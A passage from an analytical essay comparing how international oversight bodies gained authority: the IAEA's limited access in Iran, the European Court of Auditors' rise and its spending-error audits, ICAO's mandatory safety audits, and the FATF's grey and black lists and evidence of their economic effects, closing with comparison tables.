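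The Agency now has little access in Iran, but this has not made its findings false, and it has said openly what it does not know. Its November report said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews stresses that this is a gap in verification, not evidence of a bomb. In Iraq before 1991, by contrast, inspectors had access to the declared sites and issued reassuring reports that later damaged the Agency's credibility. Grossi could still tell the Security Council on 28 October that the Agency had seen no sign of repairs at Iran's damaged facilities, though this reveals much less than a count of the material inside would.

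The Agency's credibility with Iran is a separate problem. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, complained that the Board never condemned the attacks on safeguarded sites, although Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor had drawn international condemnation. He also asked whether information from inspections could help plan further strikes, and said Iran would decide on each request separately (*Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran). UNSCOM's history makes the worry about spying hard to dismiss, but Najafi based it on American threats and rewards for information, not on any proven leak by inspectors.

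He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend safeguards altogether but had not yet used it. The standard safeguards agreement has no clause allowing suspension in wartime. Iran could take the dispute to binding arbitration, which every safeguards agreement provides for, although Rockwood wrote in 2013 that no country had ever done so. Iran still recognises a duty to the Agency, because it continues to insist that it meets its obligations, but it does not take the meaningful action that the Agency's authority requires, at least at the most important sites.

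Other governments may also draw a lesson from the strikes. Iran had inspectors in its declared enrichment plants when Israel and the United States bombed them, while North Korea expelled its inspectors, built weapons and has not been attacked. In the repeated game, a government that expects to be treated as Iran was benefits less from staying in the regime and has less reason to accept a burdensome inspection.

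The agency's estimates also become less credible the longer inspectors lack access. The figure of 440.9 kg was reliable because inspectors had recently measured most of the stock, but each month without inspections gives Iran more time to move or process the material. If inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct what happened in their absence from Iranian records and whatever remains in the ruins. They did something similar in South Africa, but the government there wanted them to succeed.

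## The European Court of Auditors: an audit body that rose in status

Like the IAEA, the European Court of Auditors in Luxembourg depends on access, but mostly to invoices and contracts, and the governments it audits have a reason to provide them because they want to keep receiving EU money. Despite its name, it has no judicial powers. Its staff check whether the EU collected and spent its budget according to the rules, publish their findings and pass suspected fraud to other bodies. Governments have nevertheless raised it from a body of uncertain legal rank to one of the EU's seven institutions, formally equal to the Commission, whose spending it checks.

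### A part-time audit board

*Sixty-Five Years of Auditing Europe* (Stephenson, 2016) describes the Court's weak predecessor, the Audit Board. The Board, which began work in 1959, consisted of one official from each of the six national audit offices. They travelled to Brussels once a month for two or three days. The Commission resisted when they asked for receipts for furniture, chauffeurs and telephone calls. Euratom, the atomic energy community, objected to a visit to its research centre at Ispra in Italy because its work was confidential. The Board answered to the Council, where member governments meet. It could not demand corrections, and nobody published its reports or followed them up.

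The European Parliament had raised the idea of a proper audit office by 1964, according to CVCE's document collection *Court of Auditors*. Heinrich Aigner, a German Christian Democrat and vice-chairman of Parliament's budget committee, led the campaign. In *The case for a European Audit Office*, Aigner (1973) complained that auditing Europe's finances was a "sideline occupation". The Board had 26 staff posts, and its reports took so long to reach Parliament that the accounts for 1970 would not be approved until 1973. Some governments had begun appointing finance ministry officials to the Board, which threatened its independence.

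Aigner's main argument was that national parliaments would no longer control the Community's money, so the European Parliament should, with professional auditors to help it. From 1975 the Community was due to be funded by its own revenue from customs duties, farm levies and a share of value added tax. Newspaper stories about fraud in farm subsidies strengthened his case. The Council objected, arguably because an independent auditor would give Parliament more power, as Stephenson explains.

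Governments gave way in a treaty they signed on 22 July 1975, which also let Parliament reject the whole budget. The new body held its first session on 25 October 1977. The European Court of Auditors reports that it started with nine members and 120 staff, and now has 27 members, one from each EU country, and nearly 900 staff. The treaty did not make it a full institution, which Aigner had not asked for in 1973.

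### From auxiliary body to institution

At the swearing-in, the president of the Court of Justice called the new Court of Auditors the Community's "financial conscience", but the phrase had no legal effect. In 1982 the Court of Justice ruled in two staff disputes that the Court of Auditors was not an institution in the relevant legal sense, so nobody had needed to consult it before changing the staff rules.

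Laffan (1999), in *Becoming a 'Living Institution'*, argues that the auditors had to find their place gradually by developing their own methods and seeking cooperation from the other institutions. They became more established as financial management rose on the EU's agenda, and this brought them higher status and more powers. On her account, their legal rank changed after years of practice and growing political demand.

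The Commission was slow to cooperate with the auditors. In 1983 the heads of government asked for a report on sound financial management, and the auditors used it to criticise the Commission's systems. The Commission responded by proposing that the auditors should need the consent of whoever had requested an opinion before publishing it, but the proposal failed. During the audit of the 1989 accounts, the Commission refused to hand over information about cases in which its own financial controller had withheld approval.

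The Maastricht Treaty made the Court of Auditors an institution from 1 November 1993. Muñoz and Valls, in *European Court of Auditors*, explain that this status let it sue other institutions in the Court of Justice, at first only for failing to act. The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, also let the auditors seek the annulment of a decision, but only to protect their own rights. Maastricht also required Parliament and the Council to consider the auditors' special reports, which examine individual programmes.

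The auditors' new duty to issue an annual statement of assurance mattered more than the right to sue. The statement gave their opinion on whether the accounts were reliable and the transactions behind them lawful. They issued the first in November 1995, on the 1994 accounts. Parliament, the press and the public could compare the auditors' opinions from year to year. But the treaty did not let the auditors order a repayment, punish an official or decide whether Parliament should approve the accounts.

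The Court nearly lost its new rank a decade later, when the draft European constitution listed it among "other institutions and bodies". In December 2003 the heads of the national audit offices sent governments a resolution arguing that an external auditor should have the same status as the bodies it audits. The final treaty kept the Court as an institution. A former Spanish member of the Court credits the protest for this, though he had an interest in saying so. Unlike most defenders of the SADC Tribunal, the heads of the audit offices were senior state officials, and they acted before governments had settled the text.

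### How the yearly audit works

The auditors check a random sample of payments against EU and national rules. If a farmer claimed for ineligible land, or a town awarded a contract without the required competition, some or all of the payment counts as an error. An error is not necessarily fraud, and it is not necessarily waste either, because the town may have built a good road.

A simplified example shows how the auditors calculate an error rate from a sample. Suppose they pick 200 payments, with each payment's chance of selection proportional to its size. They find nothing wrong with 180 of them, but in the other 20, an average of 38 per cent of each payment was made in breach of the rules. The estimated error rate is 20 × 38 ÷ 200, or 3.8 per cent.

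The auditors treat anything above 2 per cent as material, meaning large enough to affect their opinion. They give a clean opinion if they find no material problem, a qualified one if problems are material but confined to part of what they examined, and an adverse one if problems are widespread.

Their report on 2025, published on 8 October 2026, contains all three. The table draws on two Brussels Times articles, *The devil in the details* and *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* (for the Commission's response), and on dpa-AFX's *Fehlerquote bei EU-Geldern bleibt hoch*.

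| What the auditors examined | Finding for 2025 | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Reliable | Clean, for the 19th year running |
| Revenue | No material error | Clean |
| €130.8 billion of ordinary spending | Estimated error of 3.8%, up from 3.6% in 2024 | Adverse, for the seventh year running |
| €45.4 billion from the pandemic recovery fund | 9 of 37 payments broke the rules | Qualified |

An error rate of 3.8 per cent on €130.8 billion comes to about €5 billion. The rate was 6.6 per cent for cohesion funds, which support jobs and poorer regions, and 3.9 per cent for agriculture and the environment. Ineligible projects or costs made up 51 per cent of the total error, breaches of procurement rules 26 per cent and missing documents 19 per cent, according to Eunews' *MFF 2028–2034* (2026). The auditors also reported 17 cases of suspected fraud.

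The rates of 3.6 and 3.8 per cent are estimates from samples, and the auditors put the true rate for 2024 between 2.6 and 4.6 per cent (The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*). If the range for 2025 is about as wide, chance could easily explain the rise. But chance is unlikely to explain the adverse opinion, because even the bottom of the 2024 range was above 2 per cent.

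The Council then makes a recommendation, and Parliament decides whether to grant the Commission discharge, the formal approval of how the Commission carried out the budget. Parliament's budgetary control committee opened the process for 2024 in October 2025, with a hearing straight after the auditors' report, and the full Parliament was due to vote in April 2026. The auditors don't recommend whether to grant discharge because they regard it as a political decision. Parliament can therefore approve a year's accounts despite an adverse opinion, and it usually has.

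### The Commission's resignation in 1999

Parliament's power over discharge contributed to the fall of a Commission. In December 1998 Parliament refused to approve the accounts for 1996. That month Paul van Buitenen, an official who had worked on the Commission's internal audits, gave members of Parliament a file on fraud and favouritism. A motion to dismiss the Commission failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232, but Parliament secured an investigation by a committee of five independent experts.

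The experts reported on 15 March. They found no commissioner who had personally profited from fraud, but they criticised favouritism, above all by Édith Cresson, the French research commissioner, who had hired her dentist as an adviser. They also concluded that commissioners had lost control of their departments and would not take responsibility. The Socialists, Parliament's largest group, withdrew the support that had helped the Commission survive in January. All twenty commissioners, led by Jacques Santer, resigned that night.

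The Commission's resignation in 1999 took an informant, the press, an outside inquiry and a Parliament willing to use its power of dismissal. Stephenson gives the Court of Auditors too much credit by attributing the resignation to financial irregularities the Court had picked up. The auditors had already withheld assurance on spending for 1994 and 1995 without any Commission resigning. Parliament had also refused discharge once before, in 1984, but that Commission was about to leave office anyway and nobody resigned. The auditors' reports did give Parliament grounds to refuse discharge and helped make the later allegations believable. Their influence also extended to the inquiry, since two of its five experts were former presidents of the Court.

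The auditors' part in a later reform is easier to trace. In a 1998 special report, they found the Commission's anti-fraud unit badly organised. Stephenson calls the report instrumental in the creation of the EU's Anti-Fraud Office, OLAF, the following year.

### Adverse opinions with few consequences

The auditors issued adverse opinions on spending every year from 1994 to 2015, milder ones for three years, and adverse ones again from 2019. The error rate was 3.8 per cent in both 2015 and 2025, though the mix of spending had changed. If the audit is meant to make the people who spend EU money follow the rules, these figures are discouraging.

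The auditors have found that breaking the rules often costs governments little. According to their press release on Presseportal, a German news service, the Commission did not adopt its first decision imposing a financial correction on cohesion funds from the 2014–2020 budget until September 2025. Member states had made corrections themselves, but the auditors could not show that the threat of a Commission decision deterred anyone. The Commission replies that it and the member states took preventive and corrective measures worth €9 billion in 2025, including suspended payments.

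By the test for audit bodies, the Commission recognises a duty to open its books and respond. The European Court of Auditors' *Gada pārskati* (2026), the Latvian edition of the 2025 report, contains more than 100 pages of replies from the institutions. Meaningful action is less consistent. Officials correct many of the errors discovered, but the same kinds return the next year. Much of the difficulty lies with the national and regional authorities that distribute most of the money, because neither the auditors nor Parliament can dismiss them.

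The Commission also disputes the size of the problem. It put the error in cohesion spending for 2025 at 2.3 per cent, about a third of the auditors' figure, as Antena 3's *CCE* reports. It argues that the two estimates are not directly comparable because the institutions have different mandates, and that error in programmes that reimburse costs falls below 2 per cent after corrections. This last figure estimates the error that will remain once officials have tried to fix it, which is different from the error in a year's payments. The auditors' random sample is the better guide to the latter, because the Commission relies partly on checks by national bodies, which can miss errors. Tony Murphy, the auditors' president, accused the Commission in 2025 of "overcooking" the disagreement.

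The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* faults the auditors too, for issuing four separate opinions and never combining them. This lets the Commission publicise the clean opinion on the accounts and play down the adverse one on spending. A single opinion would be harder to quote selectively, but it would also hide that the bookkeeping is sound while much of the spending breaks the rules.

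The Court has better access than the Audit Board had, but that access generally doesn't extend beyond the EU budget. In 2010 euro-area governments set up a private company under Luxembourg law as a rescue fund that could lend up to €440 billion. Their agreement didn't provide for public auditors, and a private firm checked the accounts. At a parliamentary hearing in 2012, the Court's then president did not press for a treaty change to widen its mandate.

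Critics have also questioned the auditors' own conduct. Maarten Engwirda, a former Dutch member, claimed that a "culture of cover-up" and political interference had affected their reports, especially before 2004. The Court of Auditors called this unfounded and cited a 2008 review by other audit offices, according to The Accountant. A review of working methods four years later could not settle whether members had softened particular reports. The Court of Auditors took Karel Pinxten, a Belgian member until 2018, to the Court of Justice over misused expenses and undeclared outside activities, and in 2021 the judges stripped him of two-thirds of his pension.

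A larger threat to the auditors' influence comes from the next EU budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Commission wants to pay governments mainly for reaching agreed targets, as the recovery fund does, instead of reimbursing their costs. Auditors can then check whether a government met its target, but the target may change. Luxembourg promised a telemedicine service for all residents but developed one for a small group. The Council approved the change, so the smaller service counted as meeting the target. The auditors have asked the Council and Parliament to fix such weaknesses before they adopt the new budget, but cannot force them to.

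## Aviation safety audits and financial crime reviews: how voluntary checks became hard to refuse

A government often loses little when the European Court of Auditors reports that it broke EU spending rules. A bad report from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can do a country far more harm, although neither body can fine anyone. ICAO, a UN agency in Montreal, audits how governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. The FATF, based in Paris, reviews how they combat money laundering and terrorist financing. After a bad result, foreign aviation regulators may restrict the country's airlines, and foreign banks may charge customers from that country more or stop serving them.

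### The American assessments of 1992

In January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash drew attention to a weakness in the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. Under the treaty, each government licenses its own pilots and certifies its own aircraft. Other governments must recognise those licences and certificates if the standards behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's, but nobody routinely checked whether they were.

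In August 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing the aviation regulators of countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to. Its inspectors visited each regulator and examined its laws, staff and inspections, but did not assess the airlines themselves. If a regulator fell short, its country's airlines could not add flights to the United States, and in the worst cases could not fly there with their own aircraft and crews. The FAA began publishing the results in September 1994, when it failed nine countries outright.

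The United States needed no new treaty for these inspections because it controlled access to the world's largest aviation market. A government could refuse the inspectors, but its airlines would suffer. Other governments had reason to dislike the arrangement, since the FAA judged them without being assessed itself.

### From volunteers to every member

In 1995 some governments raised concerns that ICAO could not ensure that its members supervised aviation properly, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO responded with a voluntary assessment programme funded by donations from members. Its assessors looked only at pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. They carried out 67 assessments in two years and found weak supervision in many parts of the world.

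The heads of national aviation authorities discussed the findings in 1997 and made 38 recommendations, including mandatory audits for all member states. According to ICAO's institutional history, the ICAO Assembly, in which every member has a vote, approved and funded regular, mandatory audits in 1998. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began on 1 January 1999.

An ICAO audit was difficult for a government to refuse for two reasons. ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget, so no government could say it couldn't afford one or accuse donors of choosing which countries to audit. Every member also had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, without changes. A government that refused would have been rejecting terms that all the others had accepted, including the United States, which ICAO audited in 2007.

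Publication came more slowly. The table follows ICAO's own account, except for the last row, which adds the year in which public notices began.

| Year | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Only the government that ICAO had assessed |
| 1999 | That government; other members saw a summary on a secure website |
| 2004 | All members saw the full report; the public saw a summary |
| 2007 | All members learned at once of any unresolved "significant safety concern" |
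| 2014 | The public also learned of these concerns, after the Assembly had asked in 2010 for a way to publish them |

Governments agreed to aviation safety audits when the results were still mostly confidential, and accepted wider disclosure once everyone was taking part. ICAO believes that openness led governments to fix problems faster. That is plausible, but the audits also became broader and more frequent over the same years, so the effect of publication is hard to isolate.

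### What an aviation audit checks

ICAO's auditors judge the regulator by eight "critical elements". The first five cover what a state must have in place: basic aviation law, detailed regulations, an organised authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three cover the authority's work: licensing and certification, surveillance, and resolving safety problems. The auditors divide these elements into hundreds of questions in eight areas, from legislation to accident investigation. For example, they may ask whether the authority has enough inspectors and then look for records of their inspections.

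The main result is a score for effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 600 questions apply to a country and the auditors find 420 of the answers satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a country could do well overall and still let an unsafe airline fly. ICAO introduced a separate finding, the significant safety concern, to deal with this. A country receives one when it lets someone who does not meet the minimum requirements use a licence or certificate, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. A country can have a low score without receiving one.

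When auditors find a possible concern, a committee at ICAO's headquarters reviews the evidence and gives the government about two weeks to respond. If the government neither fixes the problem nor shows that the auditors were wrong, ICAO confirms the concern and informs all other members. It informs the public if the problem is still unresolved after 90 days.

In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights in March, and ICAO published its safety concern in June. The FAA made its own assessment and downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand replaced its regulator, and the new authority rechecked the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

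ICAO supplied the finding in this case, and foreign regulators imposed the penalties, which each could do separately without an ICAO vote. The European Union has also kept its own list of banned airlines since 2006, based partly on ICAO's audit results. The airlines lose business because of their regulator's failings, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform.

### Participation and results

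By mid-2004 ICAO had audited 181 states, nearly all its members. In the next cycle, which ended in 2010, it carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. Governments were letting auditors examine their records, which is the test for audit bodies.

Since 2013 ICAO has monitored countries continuously, collecting self-assessments and other data throughout the year and visiting where the risk seems greatest. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* counts 50 activities in 2018, including 13 audits, 15 visits to confirm that governments had corrected earlier problems, and 20 remote checks. At 13 audits a year, auditing all 192 members at the time would have taken about 15 years. Continuous monitoring saves money and lets ICAO respond faster to new risks, but it relies more on what governments report about themselves.

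The average implementation score rose from about 60 per cent in the early 2010s to a little under 70 per cent a decade later. Governments have corrected many faults, but the average country still falls short on about three audit questions in ten, more than 25 years after the audits became mandatory. Countries with few trained inspectors cannot fix the remaining faults by passing a law, and airlines often hire away the inspectors those countries have.

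### A club without a treaty

The FATF began with a weaker legal basis. The leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. It had 16 members, no treaty, and a one-year mandate. In 1990 it issued 40 recommendations, including that countries make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers. The members then reviewed one another's progress.

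After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) added rules on terrorist financing. The hijackers had moved most of their money through ordinary bank transfers, and no bank had reported any of the transfers as suspicious. The FATF could extend its standards within weeks because no parliament had to ratify the change.

The recommendations still did not apply to non-members, so the FATF responded with a network of regional bodies whose members promise to follow its standards. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) counts nine of these bodies, covering more than 200 economies, and only 65 FATF staff in Paris. It reviews *The Bankers' Blacklist*, in which the political scientist Julia Morse studies how such a small organisation came to influence the whole world.

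In a country review, officials from other governments rate the country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They visit the country and discuss a draft report with the government before the members adopt the final version. Since 2013, reviewers have also rated how well the system works in practice, against 11 expected outcomes such as successful prosecutions.

### The blacklist and its replacement

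In June 2000 the FATF named 15 non-member countries and territories as "non-cooperative", including the Bahamas, Israel, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more the following year and encouraged its members to impose restrictions on those that did not reform. Many listed governments passed laws quickly, and Russia became a member in 2003.

The list also caused resentment, because the FATF was judging non-members by rules it had written for its own members. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank wanted a more cooperative approach, and in 2002 the FATF agreed not to start a new round of blacklisting while they tried out joint reviews. The procedure ended in 2006, when the FATF removed the last country from the list, according to Financial Regulation International's *New FATF twists on AML jurisdiction risk*.

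In February 2010, the FATF introduced a new system with two lists. Countries on what became known as the grey list have serious weaknesses but have promised, at a high political level, to fix them by agreed dates. The blacklist is for countries that pose the greatest risk. The FATF has called for countermeasures, such as restricting financial transactions, only against Iran and North Korea. When it blacklisted Myanmar in 2022, it asked only for closer scrutiny.

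FATF members can now appear on the lists too. The FATF considers listing a country if it fails a set number of recommendations, then gives it time to improve before deciding. The threshold makes the decision look less arbitrary than it did in 2000, though members still decide by consensus.

The FATF was influential before it had an open-ended mandate. Ministers repeatedly renewed its mandate for fixed periods until April 2019, when they made it open-ended. It still has no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

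### How banks turn a listing into a cost

Although the grey list does not require banks to stop doing business with anyone, national laws based on the FATF's standards require them to examine risky customers more closely, and regulators punish banks that don't. In a talk about her book, Morse said fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and mentioned a single penalty of $1.1 billion, partly for sanctions breaches, against the British bank Standard Chartered.

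The rules do not define exactly which customers are risky, so banks use scoring systems in which a customer's country is a major factor. The FATF's list is easy to include in these systems. Payments from a listed country may take longer and require more staff time. Credit rating agencies also report the listing to investors.

Suppose an international bank earns $50,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a small bank abroad and spends $20,000 a year on checking that bank. If a listing raises the cost of the checks to $60,000, the international bank loses $10,000 a year on the account. It can raise its fees or close the account, and the risk of a fine makes closing it more attractive. The small bank's customers then pay more to trade or to receive money from relatives abroad.

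Bankers usually resist regulation, but those in the listed country now have a reason to ask for it. In the Philippines, the companies that transfer migrants' earnings were important advocates of reform. A listed country's government cannot end the extra scrutiny by lobbying the FATF, because the FATF never ordered it. As Zerden explains, foreign banks apply it on their own.

### What Morse found

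In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) tested this argument by comparing how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had any law against it in 2001. Only about 20 had a strong one in 2009, but more than 100 did by 2015. The increase followed the introduction of the new lists.

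| | Listed countries | Unlisted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Had a strong law in 2009 | 0% | About 20% |
| Estimated chance of adopting one within 60 months | Almost 100% | About 25% |

She also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, while the table shows a chance only about four times as high. The figures are consistent if eight refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment, as is usual in studies of how long something takes. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still have no strong law after 60 months, then at eight times the rate about 10 per cent (0.75⁸) of listed countries would still have none, and about 90 per cent would have adopted one.

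The difference is very large, and Morse found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as her explanation predicts. But the FATF lists the countries with the weakest systems, which have the most room to improve, and makes a better law a condition of removal. Germany and Brazil, which were not on the list, took longer to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries did, perhaps because nobody had set them a deadline. The study is strong evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence that lost business is the reason.

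### Do the lists really drive money away?

Morse also estimated that listing a country reduced international banks' lending to its banks by about 14 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce the standards at all. In later work they repeated her analysis and found that gaps in the economic data had reduced her sample of listed countries from 47 to ten. When they included all 47 and 88 countries that were never listed, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. They also found no significant harm to foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

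The damage from a FATF listing is hard to find, and one explanation is that banks have better information than the FATF's list. They consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist firms. On this view, governments reform because they still believe a listing will hurt them. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and campaigners have warned of economic harm to make governments comply, and how governments have used the same warning to weaken opposition to new laws.

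The most recent evidence again suggests that grey-listing has a real cost. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, uses two methods to study it. The first compares money flows around the time of a listing with an estimate of what they would have been without it, accounting for many economic conditions. The second looks for a sudden change on the date the FATF publishes its decision.

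With the first method, inflows of bank money and capital fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. The second method gave a similar drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after the FATF removed them from the list. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in those most open to trade and foreign capital.

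That concentration may help explain why studies of all listed countries find so little effect. But the second method assumes that nothing else important changed when the list came out, which is hard to guarantee for economies that were often already in trouble. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a study of international payment messages, in which listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but showed no clear change in the number they sent. Listing therefore seems likely to impose a moderate cost on countries that depend on foreign banks, but the size of that cost is uncertain.

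The FATF's authority may depend as much on governments' belief that blacklisting is costly as on its actual cost. One official told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". A government that reforms to avoid a listing never finds out what the listing would have cost, so an exaggerated fear can last for years.

### Treaty body and club compared

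Both bodies judge how well a government supervises an industry and leave the supervision of individual firms to that government. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows this approach for a proposed AI body. The aviation and financial crime bodies came to it from different starting points.

| | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty of 1944 | A political decision by governments |
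| Membership | 193 states | 40 members, plus nine regional bodies |
| Who adopts the standards | A council that all members elect | The 40 members, by consensus |
| Who reviews countries | ICAO's audit teams | Mainly officials from other governments |
| What it publishes | Summary results and unresolved safety concerns | Full reports and two lists of countries |
| Who imposes the cost | Foreign aviation regulators | Foreign banks and investors |

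ICAO's treaty bound every member from the beginning. Governments had already accepted the standards, so auditors were only checking whether they met them. But almost 20 years passed between the first complaints about missing checks and the first public safety notices, because nearly all governments had to agree to each step. The FATF's founders could change its rules among themselves and then present them to everyone else. They moved faster, but other countries were left with a grievance that ICAO's members do not have, because the rules were decided without them.

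Who enforces a standard also affects how easily a penalty can be lifted. An aviation regulator can restrict a particular country's flights, explain what the country must do to regain access, and lift the restriction on a set date. Banks make thousands of separate decisions, and nobody can order them to return once a country has reformed. Morse makes this point about Russia, which many companies left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine even though no sanction required them to, and where they might not return after a settlement.

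Neither system needs a collective decision to punish a country, so no government can veto enforcement the way some have at the WTO and in the UN Security Council. A Thai airline or a Panamanian bank can lose business as soon as one foreign regulator or bank acts. The force of the penalty therefore depends on how much a country needs foreign markets. It is weak against North Korea, which has little access left to lose, and against the United States, which is too important for most banks to avoid.

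The grey list meets both parts of the test for authority in fact, at least formally. A listed government recognises a duty by promising to carry out an action plan, and it then usually changes its laws. It is unclear whether it would do so without the threat. Governments comply with aviation audits out of the same mixture of obligation and fear, though the treaty gives them a better reason to regard the standards as their own.

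### Objections, replies and reforms to 2026

Critics often accuse the FATF of listing countries selectively. Morse found that at least 18 official allies of the United States had appeared on the list, which partly answers the criticism. Turkey, a member of both NATO and the FATF, was listed in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. The criticism is stronger for the largest financial centres. The United States has never been listed, although its trust and property laws have helped people hide money there. Morse points out that even a small share of criminal money in such a large system could exceed all the money laundered in a small country.

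Politics also limits what the FATF does about its own members. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's requests. A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that some members' political manoeuvring and the FATF's weak response to it undermine the organisation's work. But the alternatives may be worse. When the European Commission proposed its own stricter list in 2019, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, EU governments unanimously rejected it.

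A second complaint is that countries change their laws and little else. According to *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024), 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, with wealthy countries among the worst offenders.

The evidence on terrorism is mixed. Morse reports that countries have fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting a comprehensive law, but says this does not prove that the law was the cause. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after the listing. Countries with growing terrorist movements may be more likely to be listed, so this result does not show that listing fails. Neither comparison shows what would have happened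 without the FATF.

In its fifth round of reviews, which began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, the FATF has responded by giving more weight to whether a country's system works in practice. This is harder to judge consistently than whether the country has the right laws, and governments disagree about what an effective system looks like. The FATF may therefore get better information but face more disputes about its ratings.

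The harm to poor countries is the most serious objection, because the people who bear it have no influence over the rules. Morse describes Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once served local ones and only one remains. For a time Vanuatu and Nauru had none. Banks withdrew partly because of the lists and partly because of rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, connects those rules to less trade finance in weaker economies. Still, a country with little financial crime can spend scarce money on meeting FATF standards and lose banking services anyway.

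In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on countries that pose more risk to the international financial system, giving priority to its own members, high-income countries and others with large financial sectors. The least developed countries normally go on the list only if members see a significant risk, and these countries can have two years to improve first instead of one. In February 2025 the FATF also revised its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. These changes may reduce the number of poor countries on the list, but they cannot force banks to reopen unprofitable accounts.

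Non-members have gained only slightly more influence over the rules. Regional bodies can send delegations to FATF meetings, and in 2025 the FATF began inviting a few of their members as guests, starting with the Cayman Islands and Senegal. The FATF's own 40 members still set standards for more than 200 economies by consensus. In June 2026 they put one non-member, Iraq, on the grey list for the second time and removed another, Namibia, along with one other jurisdiction, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*.

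## What the cases share and where they differ

Southern Africa's leaders stopped the SADC Tribunal from working even though it had a treaty and the power to issue binding judgments. The FATF has neither, yet dozens of governments rewrote their laws to satisfy it. The table shows how ten of the bodies described so far won acceptance. The dates for wider acceptance are approximate and mark when people beyond the original parties began to act on a body's findings.

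| Body | Formal powers at founding | First accepted findings | Years to wider acceptance | Who did the enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Binding rulings; answers to national judges | 1963, on Dutch customs duty | 12 to 27 after 1963, as national high courts came round | National judges |
| ICJ | Binding judgments between consenting states | 1953, on islets that Britain and France both claimed | No steady rise; many states stayed away from the 1960s to the 1980s | The losing government |
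| WTO Appellate Body | Rulings that losers could not block | 1996, on American petrol rules | Under 5 after 1995 | Winning governments, by threatening tariffs |
| SADC Tribunal | Binding rulings; individuals could sue | None in a major case | Never reached | Heads of state, who did not act |
| East African Court of Justice | Binding rulings; individuals could sue | 2007, on Kenya's regional deputies | Partial: rights lawyers, but not traders | Neighbouring governments |
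| ECOWAS court | Binding rulings; individuals could sue from 2005 | 2008, when Niger had to compensate a former slave | Partial: campaigners, but not several governments | Governments, under pressure from campaigners |
| IAEA | Inspections where a state agreed | 1960s, at small reactors | About 15 after 1957 | Its Board and the Security Council |
| European Court of Auditors | Access to accounts; published reports | Clearest in 1998–99, on the anti-fraud unit | 16 after 1977, judged by its rise in rank | The Commission, Parliament and national agencies |
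| ICAO audits | Mandatory audits of regulators | Late 1990s, in voluntary assessments | 5 after 1999 | Foreign aviation regulators |
| FATF | Recommendations to its own members | 2000–01, by blacklisted governments | About 11 after 1989 | Banks |

The next table follows the same bodies through their worst period to 2026.

| Body | Main crisis | Change in status | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
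| EU Court of Justice | Poland's refusals, 2021 | Broader jurisdiction as EU law grew | Record number of references in 2025 |
| ICJ | South West Africa ruling, 1966 | Same powers; some states withdrew consent | Full docket; governments at war ignore its orders |
| WTO Appellate Body | American block on appointments from 2017 | Same powers; no quorum since 2019 | No members; some states use a substitute |
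| SADC Tribunal | Zimbabwe's campaign, 2009–12 | Suspended | No judges; ministers discuss reviving it |
| East African Court of Justice | Kenya's treaty amendments, 2006 | New appeals division; two-month deadline | Working |
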